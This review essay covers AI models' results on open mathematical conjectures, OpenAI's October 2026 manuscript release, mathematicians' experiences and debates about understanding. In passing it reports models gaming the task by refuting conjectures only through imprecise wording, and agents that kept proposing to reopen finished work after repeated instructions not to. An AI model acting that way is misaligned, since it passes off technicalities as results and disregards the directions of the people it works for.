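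Most conjectures are little known. Mathematicians often put one at the end of a paper because it seems true but they have no time to pursue it. The dataset OpenConjecture collects such conjectures from new preprints. Jenne and colleagues drew 200 papers at random from it and took one conjecture from each. They made up to three passes over the conjectures, and each later pass included only those still unresolved.

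| Pass | Model | Conjectures tried | Counterexamples | Proofs | Share resolved | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 49 | 33 | 41% | $0.97 |
| 2 | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 15 | 11 | 22% | $0.41 |
| 3 | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 6 | 11 | 18% | $1.71 |

In total, the models proposed 70 counterexamples and 55 proofs. Of these, 84% passed a review by a fresh instance of the model that had written them, which covers about 105 of the 200 conjectures. Each conjecture that went through all three passes cost roughly $3. No expert checked the solutions, and Jenne and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a rate of newly solved problems.

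The true rate depends on how lenient the reviewer is. Suppose it accepts a share s of correct solutions and a share f of wrong ones. If a share c of the proposed solutions are correct, then

c·s + (1 − c)·f = 0.84.

With s = 95% and f = 30%, c is 83%, so the pass rate happens to be about right. But if the reviewers were as lenient as Claude Opus 4.8 was in Kong and colleagues' test, c would be only 64%, or about 80 correct solutions out of 125. Other models reviewed these solutions, so this is only an illustration.

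#### Counterexamples to what the authors wrote

The graph with one vertex and the trivial group are extreme cases, but the model reviewers judged that a significant share of the counterexamples from the first two passes exploited imprecise wording. One reviewer concluded that a solution relied on a missing geometric hypothesis and left the intended conjecture intact. The first prompt had told the model to interpret the conjecture as intended, but that instruction wasn't enough to prevent this. In some solutions, the model explained that it had refuted the conjecture "exactly as stated" and then proposed amendments that would rescue it.

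Such a counterexample lets the author correct the statement, but it doesn't settle the question the author cares about. If only proofs counted, the share of conjectures with a proposed solution would fall from 62.5% to 27.5%.

About 60% of the counterexamples that passed review in the first two passes were "off the shelf", meaning they would be on a specialist's standard list of things to try. The reviewers rated the rest as standard constructions. In the third pass, five of the six counterexamples needed a less obvious choice. Apparently many authors had published their conjectures without trying the standard examples, and the first two passes had already found most of the conjectures that those examples refute.

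Nine of the proofs were for conjectures that a later preprint or a revision of the original paper had already settled, although three of these included an independent argument. The nine conjectures had remained in the dataset despite two rounds of filtering by models to remove those that were no longer open. As in the DeepMind run, some problems counted as "open" only because nobody had yet found the solution in the literature.

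#### What asking for citations did

First Proof's referees had complained about missing references, so Jenne and colleagues asked for precise citations in the first prompt. The responses did include citations, with a median of two and an average of 3.3, not counting the paper that posed the conjecture.

But the models also searched the literature heavily, with a median of 18 web searches per conjecture. The responses seemed to focus more on whether someone had solved the problem than on solving it. Jenne and colleagues therefore turned web search off for the second and third passes and told the models not to discuss the status of the conjecture. The median stayed at two citations, but about 60% of citations now gave only the name of a theorem or result, up from 20% in the first pass. More than half of the first-pass citations had pointed to a specific preprint, article or other paper, which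 a reader can look up.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the request itself, because the model, the tools and the remaining problems changed at the same time. The counts also don't show whether the cited works support the claims, and citations that didn't were the more serious fault in First Proof. A reasonable precaution is to ask for the proof first, then search the literature in a separate call.

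#### Failed attempts that look promising

The unresolved attempts contained a median of five to eight proved statements each. Many looked nearly finished, but attempts with more text or more lemmas were no more likely to lead to a solution in the next pass. One third-pass response reported that the central inequality in the previous attempt was false.

The notes were of some use, since seven of the 11 proofs in the third pass built on earlier attempts. The other four took a new approach. A user who returns to a problem with a stronger model could try it once with the old notes and once without.

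### OpenAI's October release

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this much computation costs between $100 and $1,000.

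OpenAI consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study about how to publish the results. The release partly addresses Tao's objections by giving the number of problems attempted and the average cost. The extent of human guidance remains harder to assess, because OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results.

The average also leaves out some variation. One of the most important papers proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. OpenAI says this result didn't come from its standard procedure, so it may have taken far more than three hours.

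#### What the 372 groups contain

The figures 372 and 4,000 count different things, so their ratio, about 9%, may not be the success rate. A group can contain several papers. *OpenAI Math Collection* includes separate papers on the graph problems Max-Cut and Vertex Cover in its group on the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to approximate. OpenAI may have posed these as one problem or as several.

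The rate falls to 6% if only full solutions count. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI presents another 27% of the 372 as solutions of special cases. About 156 groups, or 4% of the problems posed, came with a complete Lean proof.

Only 78 results (21%) were counterexamples, compared with 56% of the solutions proposed for the random conjectures. The difference is probably due more to the problems than to the models. Famous conjectures have usually survived decades of attempts to disprove them, so any easy counterexamples would already have been found.

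#### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two used its construction. By October 10, OpenAI had repaired 14 other proofs.

Seventeen corrections among 722 manuscripts would be 2.4%, but that figure counts only the errors found in the first four days, and nobody can referee 722 research papers in that time. The true share of faulty manuscripts could be well above 2.4%, and the early corrections alone can't show by how much. If readers had properly checked only a tenth of the manuscripts, about 72, and all 17 corrections came from those, the rate among checked papers would be 24%. OpenAI warns in its notes on the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

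The sign error also shows how errors spread when a model builds on its own results. The release includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary polynomial equation has a solution in fractions, a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. That proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers had an independent 90% chance of being correct, the whole argument would have a 73% chance of holding. Referees would have to check all three papers, two of which are in a different area of number theory.

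For the results with Lean proofs, the remaining doubt is mostly about the formal statements. Leech and colleagues reported that, as of October 10, nobody had confirmed that these match the original problems, though the statement about the zeta function is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition. According to Buzzard's count, some of the statements don't cover the paper's main theorem. OpenAI said it would add more formalizations as it obtained them, which should gradually replace doubts about long arguments with doubts about formal statements, which are easier to resolve.

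One of the results now has independent support. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November implies that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 1/2, and so none above 7/8. The proof doesn't cover the related Dirichlet L-functions, for which the October paper also claims the 7/8 bound.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Run | Problems posed | What counts as success | Success rate | Errors among proposed solutions |
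|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's Aletheia, Erdős problems | about 700 | People judge that it solves the intended problem | 2% | 68.5% wrong, another 25% beside the point |
| Tsoukalas and colleagues, Erdős statements | 353 | Lean accepts a proof or disproof | 2.5% | Almost none, by design |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Lean accepts, for at most $300 | 3% | Almost none, by design |
| The same model, repeated attempts | 68 | Lean accepts at least one attempt | 7% | Almost none, by design |
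| OpenAI, October release | about 4,000 | OpenAI publishes a result, including partial ones | 9% | Unknown; 17 corrections in four days |
| The same, full solutions only | about 4,000 | OpenAI presents the problem as solved | 6% | Unknown |
| The same, Lean proofs only | about 4,000 | The result has a complete Lean proof | 4% | Almost none for the formal statements |
| GPT models, OpenConjecture | 200 | Another instance of the model approves | 52% | 16% failed review; true rate unknown |

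The choice of problems probably matters most. The random conjectures cost about $3 each to attempt, yet their success rate was many times higher than that of the problems on which Epoch AI spent $300. Lenient review can't explain a gap that large, because the rate would still be about 26% if only half of the approved solutions were right. Many of the random conjectures were a few months old, and perhaps nobody but the people who posed them had tried them, whereas most of Bloom's 68 problems had received decades of attention.

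The definition of success matters almost as much. OpenAI's rate falls from 9% to 4% when only results with complete Lean proofs count. The DeepMind run's rate would rise from 2% to 9% if every technically correct solution counted. The two 9% rates match by coincidence. Most of the technically correct solutions from DeepMind's run missed the point of the problem, whereas OpenAI's release includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

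The projects also used different models. Aletheia ran months before GPT-6 Astra existed, and OpenAI used a model that it still hadn't released in October. Only FrontierMath Erdős ran several models on the same problems. The newest model solved two and the other four solved none, but a difference of two problems out of 68 could be luck. The repeated attempts are better evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do, since it solved problem 74 all six times.

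Some problems in these lists can't be solved in the form required. FrontierMath Erdős has three separate problems on whether the smallest number of colours for a certain colouring of the plane is exactly five, six or seven. A proof that five aren't enough refutes the first statement and leaves the other two open, so one theorem can count as one success out of three. Epoch AI also has a test that requires each solution to be an explicit object, such as a graph. It estimates that no such object exists for 10 to 40% of the problems, so no model could score 100%.

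The most useful rate for a particular problem comes from the run whose problems resemble it. A conjecture from last month's preprint has a fair chance of getting a plausible answer for a few dollars. If that answer is a counterexample, the first thing to check is whether it exploits the wording. For a well-studied problem, the evidence suggests a chance of a few per cent, though it was probably higher for the unreleased model that OpenAI used in October. Neither figure is the probability that a claimed solution is right. The DeepMind run is the only one here in which people systematically judged the prose solutions, and its system is now about a year old.

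## What working mathematicians report

First-hand accounts cover much that solve rates leave out, including the time it takes to write a problem down properly, the days a reader can lose on a bad proof, and the useful remark in a proof that fails. But these accounts come from people who chose to use particular models in particular fields and who rarely kept records, so they are better evidence of how models help or waste time than of how often they do either.

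### Pixton's account

In August 2026, Pixton estimated that language models speed up his research by at most about 15%, although he uses them fairly often. His main bottleneck is his own understanding, which depends mostly on how long he has spent thinking about the mathematics or discussing it with other mathematicians. Models save him time on code, diagrams and literature search, but those tasks never took up much of his week.

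If a share s of someone's work took no time and the rest took as long as before, they would work 1/(1 − s) times as fast. For tasks that fill 13% of the week, even a tool that did them instantly would make the person only about 15% faster.

When Pixton needs code, he describes the computation in ordinary words to a coding agent and checks the results as he would check his own. In one literature search, he was looking for a natural vector space, attached to a connected graph, whose dimension is the graph's number of spanning trees. This is hard to find by keyword, but a model got him very close immediately. He still has to follow the citations himself.

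He finds models poor at explaining papers. Their explanations are either full of unimportant details, with no indication of what matters, or so condensed that they become wrong or meaningless. He considers reading a model's summary of a paper one of the most dangerous uses, because the summary can omit a critical hypothesis of the main theorem. He would rather skim the introduction. Models do help him clear up a specific confusion after he has read the paper.

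Language models are better at sanity checks. Pixton might suspect that a statement has a standard proof he has forgotten, for example that any convex polytope can be cut into simplices without adding new vertices. Or he might believe two statements that seem to contradict each other. He writes a self-contained description, which can take a while when the problem has its own conventions, and then waits up to three hours for a serious reply, so he usually asks just before taking a break. Often, writing the description is enough to settle the question. He can read a counterexample or a short standard proof quickly, but if the model replies that the statement needs a long argument from deep results, he has to check the model's work instead of having it check his.

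Pixton's attempts to get proofs have gone worse. He once asked a model to prove a statement by an approach he suggested, and it returned a proof in four steps. The first step contained a small observation he hadn't noticed. Each of the other three relied on a very believable lemma with an extremely sketchy or incorrect justification. Because he cared about the result, he spent a few days trying to understand the lemmas and get the model to repair them. He eventually replaced all three with a better argument of his own, and concluded that he should have noted the observation and ignored the rest.

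That response would get no credit on a proof test, but it contained something useful. It also took up several days, which would not show up in any test result. Pixton now reads perhaps the first paragraph of an attempt, looking for a new perspective, and may not try to verify a long proof at all.

He also says that much of his work consists of open-ended tasks, such as finding a good formula for some quantity. Most tests leave these out, and models seem to have more trouble with them than with "prove or disprove P". A high score on First Proof or FrontierMath may therefore be weak evidence of how well a model does this part of research.

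### More favourable accounts

In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the pseudonymous blogger dynomight (2026) reports being around 50% more productive with AI. It often does in minutes what would have taken hours, but dynomight finds it still bad at some parts of the work and also wants to understand the result. The formula above gives a 50% gain if a third of someone's work becomes instantaneous. So the gap between 15% and 50% could come from how the two people spend their time, even if they agree about what the models can do. Neither timed comparable work with and without a model.

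The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had a better experience with proofs. In May, he thought a result that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found in under two hours would make a perfectly reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD thesis (quoted in Logic Matters, *On the mathematical abilities of LLMs*, 2026). In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (August 2026), Gowers rejected the idea that models are good only at counterexamples. He also argued that they can't yet be better than people at every part of mathematics, because at their speed they would then produce a flood of results. Two months later, OpenAI released results on 372 open problems at once, which weakens that argument.

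Geordie Williamson told Quanta Magazine that he can now run an experiment in 20 minutes that would have taken two weeks, though most of the time it doesn't work. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who also spoke to Quanta, estimates that he spends about two thirds of his time using AI. With Tao and two others, he tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini writes programs and a genetic algorithm improves them, on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known result on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thinks an expert could have found any one of these results in a few months, but the team got comparable results in a day or two in fields where many of them weren't experts.

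Ravi Vakil's experience contradicts Pixton's complaint about explanations. Vakil and his colleagues asked systems built on Gemini to prove a simple case of a theorem about ways of placing spheres in certain spaces. The proof was elegant and correct, and they could follow it line by line. It revealed a structure that suggested how to prove the general case. They sketched the general proof and had a model fill in the details. Pixton has rarely found even one useful observation in models' proof attempts, so the difference may be due to the problem as much as the system.

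### The three-quarters estimate

In *How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*, researchers who study the theory of machine learning give their impression that "perhaps only three-quarters" of AI-generated proofs are correct. They don't give a number of proofs or a grading method. People sometimes quote the figure as a University of Washington estimate. The essay is on a university website, but it seems to come from Amazon's research blog, and the figure isn't a university measurement.

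The impression seems to come mainly from a 50-page paper they wrote with AI agents in three weeks instead of the usual months. They already knew the outline of the proofs and gave the agents sketches to complete. Completing a sketch is much easier than finding a proof from the statement alone, so we can infer little about open problems from the estimate. Even at this rate, a paper with ten such proofs would contain two or three wrong ones on average before anyone corrected them.

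The agents in the essay proved a simple lemma that the researchers didn't know, which shortened the main argument. They also kept proposing to return to a finished subproject after being told repeatedly not to, and could write complex working code quickly but then get stuck for hours on printing a loop counter. In *The spiky mathematical intelligence of LLMs*, Vatter describes the same unevenness in proofs, where models can solve problems that most people need years of study to approach but still frequently stumble on basic logic.

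### Who gives these accounts

Johannes Schmitt told Quanta Magazine that many researchers stop talking to a model once they find that all its answers are slightly wrong. He keeps going because he can ignore the bad ideas and use the good ones. People with his tolerance for errors are more likely to become regular users, and regular users write most of the accounts. Some mathematicians don't try the models at all. In a statement published by the University of Edinburgh, the Fields medallist Peter Scholze explains that he develops his ideas without AI and avoids reading AI-generated text as best he can.

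Some users also have ties to AI companies. Ryu took a leave of absence from UCLA to join OpenAI a few months after his ChatGPT-assisted proof. Gowers discloses that he has free access to OpenAI's Pro models, sometimes before release, but reports no payment. These ties don't make their reports false, but they are a reason not to average the reports into a rate.

None of these figures comes from a survey of a random sample of mathematicians, which would avoid much of this problem. The nearest substitute is reporting from the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that a fair number of those present said AI had helped their research in limited ways. "A fair number" isn't a percentage, and people at a congress aren't a random sample either. Epoch AI's count of preprints that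 acknowledge using AI covers many more people, but it measures use rather than benefit.

The accounts also go out of date quickly. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls being asked at a dinner on November 19 whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still several years away. He advised against being sure of such things, and woke up the next morning to the news of Alpöge's proof.

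### Working habits and the evidence for them

The habits that users describe are fairly similar, but experiments support only some of them.

| Habit | Who describes it | Experimental evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for something quick to check | Pixton | No direct test |
| State all definitions and conventions | Pixton | No direct test; misread terms have caused failures |
| Use code to compute examples | Pixton, Carbone | Good for exact arithmetic, mostly with older models |
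| Open the cited papers | Pixton | First Proof's referees often found faulty or missing references |
| Have other models look for errors | Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)* | Models catch many errors but also approve many wrong proofs |
| Start afresh after an error | Few, and only in part | Mixed |
| Encourage the model | Gómez-Serrano | No measurements |

Asking for something quick to check needs little experimental support, since the benefit is mostly saved time. A user who spends one minute on each bad answer can tolerate many more of them than one who spends a day. After opening a cited paper, the user also has to check that it contains the claimed theorem.

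Najib Idrissi, a mathematician at Université Paris Cité, gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. He doesn't let the models decide by vote whether the argument is right, but their objections often save him time. This is a good way to use a lenient checker, because Kong and colleagues' figures imply that its rejections are more informative than its approvals. Idrissi can also check a specific objection much faster than the whole proof.

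The advice to start afresh has the weakest support. A new conversation seems sensible because the model otherwise continues from text that contains the error, and Pixton's days of failed repairs are a good argument for stopping early. But the Amazon essay describes correcting errors and continuing successfully, as long as the user can identify them. In December 2025, Carbone advised keeping a difficult problem in a single chat so that the model has all the previous steps. The experiments are just as divided. In Klingner and colleagues' test, some models did better and others worse when given their own failed Lean proofs. Ryu's compromise of moving only the verified parts into a new prompt seems the best default.

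Gómez-Serrano noticed that AlphaEvolve worked better when the prompt included phrases such as "You can do this", and said that nobody knows why. The effect is plausible because small changes in wording had large effects on 2022 models, but a few good runs with encouraging prompts could also be luck.

### Correct proofs that are hard to read

A correct proof can still take days to understand, and First Proof's reviewers found some correct solutions badly written. *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026) argues that current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs are often cryptic and badly motivated, with elaborate calculations and unnecessary complications. People's early drafts often have these faults too, but mathematicians try to fix them.

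Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, tried to measure such differences. Their test, ProofRank, uses 382 hard competition problems with known final answers and compares two models only on problems that both solved with a complete justification. It has five measures:

- **Conciseness.** A strong model shortens each proof as far as it can without changing the argument. The measure is the number of words in the original divided by the number in the shortened version, and lower is more concise.
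- **Computational ease.** A model judges which of two proofs relies less on heavy algebra, enumeration and case checking.
- **Cognitive simplicity.** A model judges which proof is easier to follow, given its techniques and the connections the reader has to make.
- **Diversity.** Each model solves a problem four times, and the score depends on how varied its methods are.
- **Adaptivity.** The model has to solve a problem by a technique that people have used for it, such as coordinates instead of classical geometry.

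The comparisons produce ratings, and a model rated 400 points above another wins about 73% of the time. These are the results for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy | Conciseness | Computational ease | Cognitive simplicity | Diversity | Adaptivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.4% | 1944 | 1609 | 1256 | 1135 | 1619 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 1295 | 1566 | 1338 | 1236 | 1484 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.0% | 1973 | 1636 | 1306 | 1246 | 1431 |
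| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.7% | 165 | 1027 | 1169 | 1287 | 1264 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 29.3% | 1051 | 1414 | 1215 | 1175 | 1011 |

The models differ most in conciseness. Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs were on average 3.5 times as long as necessary, partly because it kept restating the goal and the result. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would win almost 99% of comparisons with it on conciseness. Accuracy correlates strongly with adaptivity (0.89), which requires a correct proof, but only weakly with the other four measures (0.2 to 0.4), so the most accurate model may not write the most readable proofs.

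Users can ask for a different style, but this may lower accuracy. A mild request for brevity raised the median conciseness rating by 634 points and lowered accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. A stronger request raised the rating by 1,114 points and lowered accuracy by 10.9 percentage points, and one model's accuracy fell by 31.7 points. The shortened proofs often skipped a critical step or asserted it without proof. Pixton complained of the same two extremes in models' explanations. It is probably safer to get a complete proof first, then ask separately for a shorter version and keep the original for checking, though ProofRank didn't test this.

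A proof that looks simple is also no more likely to be right. When Petrov and colleagues included incorrect solutions in the comparisons, 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models fell, because many wrong proofs looked shorter or easier than the correct ones.

ProofRank is a limited measure of readability because it uses school-level problems, a model makes most of the judgements, and nobody asked readers which proofs had helped them. Experts may want shorter proofs than students do, which is why Petrov and colleagues treat adaptivity as the only property for which a higher score is always better.

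### The Fields medallists' declaration

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), posted on September 11, contains a declaration that Tao and 24 other Fields medallists signed. OpenAI had announced its Navier–Stokes solution earlier that week. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had been publicly optimistic about AI for years and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months before.

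The medallists accept that models can now solve major problems. They argue that solving a problem is only a tool and a proxy for the real goal of understanding. When people solved a famous problem, the solution nearly always contained new ideas, and other mathematicians spent years discussing and simplifying them until a student could learn them from a textbook. Companies that use famous problems as a benchmark can skip that work. They rush to announce solutions without isolating the new methods or properly citing earlier work. The medallists fear that mass-producing "true/false" statements will destroy fertile ground, and that students will lose the problems on which they develop their skills.

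Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, agrees that people learn a lot from working on a problem, even if they don't solve it. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences of cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27 and 64 have differences 7, 19 and 37, the differences of those are 12 and 18, and the difference of those is 6. He found that taking repeated differences of nth powers always leads to the constant n!. This didn't prove the theorem, but it later helped him understand polynomials. He declined to sign because he thinks mathematicians' motives lie on a spectrum. Some solve problems to understand, while others, including him, value understanding largely because it helps them solve problems.

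Other critics think the medallists should have looked harder at their own profession. Pachter (2026), in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*, argues that the mathematical community hasn't put understanding first either, and hasn't nurtured its students and ideas. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, argues similarly in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that universities have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing them. This is a fair criticism of the profession, but it doesn't answer the medallists' worry. If the old incentives already favoured results over understanding, making results much easier to produce could make that worse.

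In the other response, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians can interpret an AI proof after it appears, as they do with difficult human proofs. They already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is too long for any one person to absorb.

A preprint from January 2026 shows that this can work. Williamson, Jordan Ellenberg and three colleagues were studying the network of all arrangements of n cards, in which swapping two cards leads from one arrangement to another. They wanted pairs of arrangements with the most complex network between them, as measured by the d-invariant. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of Python that nobody understood at first. Ellenberg then noticed that when n is a power of 2, such as 16, the program shrinks to about five lines. The mathematicians analysed the short version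 and discovered that these networks contain enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which they hadn't asked for. Williamson told Quanta Magazine that the structure had been "sitting there for 50 years in front of our nose". Mathematicians also found a geometric explanation for the Jacobian counterexample within days.

A five-line program and a map with three coordinates are about as easy to read as a machine's output gets, yet experts badly wanted to know why each one worked. Cohn gives the example of Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a question about sums of whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little impact because other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much more certain than Mochizuki's, but its millions of lines of Lean were even less readable when they appeared.

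Nguyen's reply therefore depends on whether people, perhaps with help from models, can digest results about as fast as models produce them. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's 372 October results if they understood them. For most of those results, someone would first have to spend days or weeks on a proof that is not their own, and Cohn points out that mathematicians currently get less credit for polishing a discovery than for making one.
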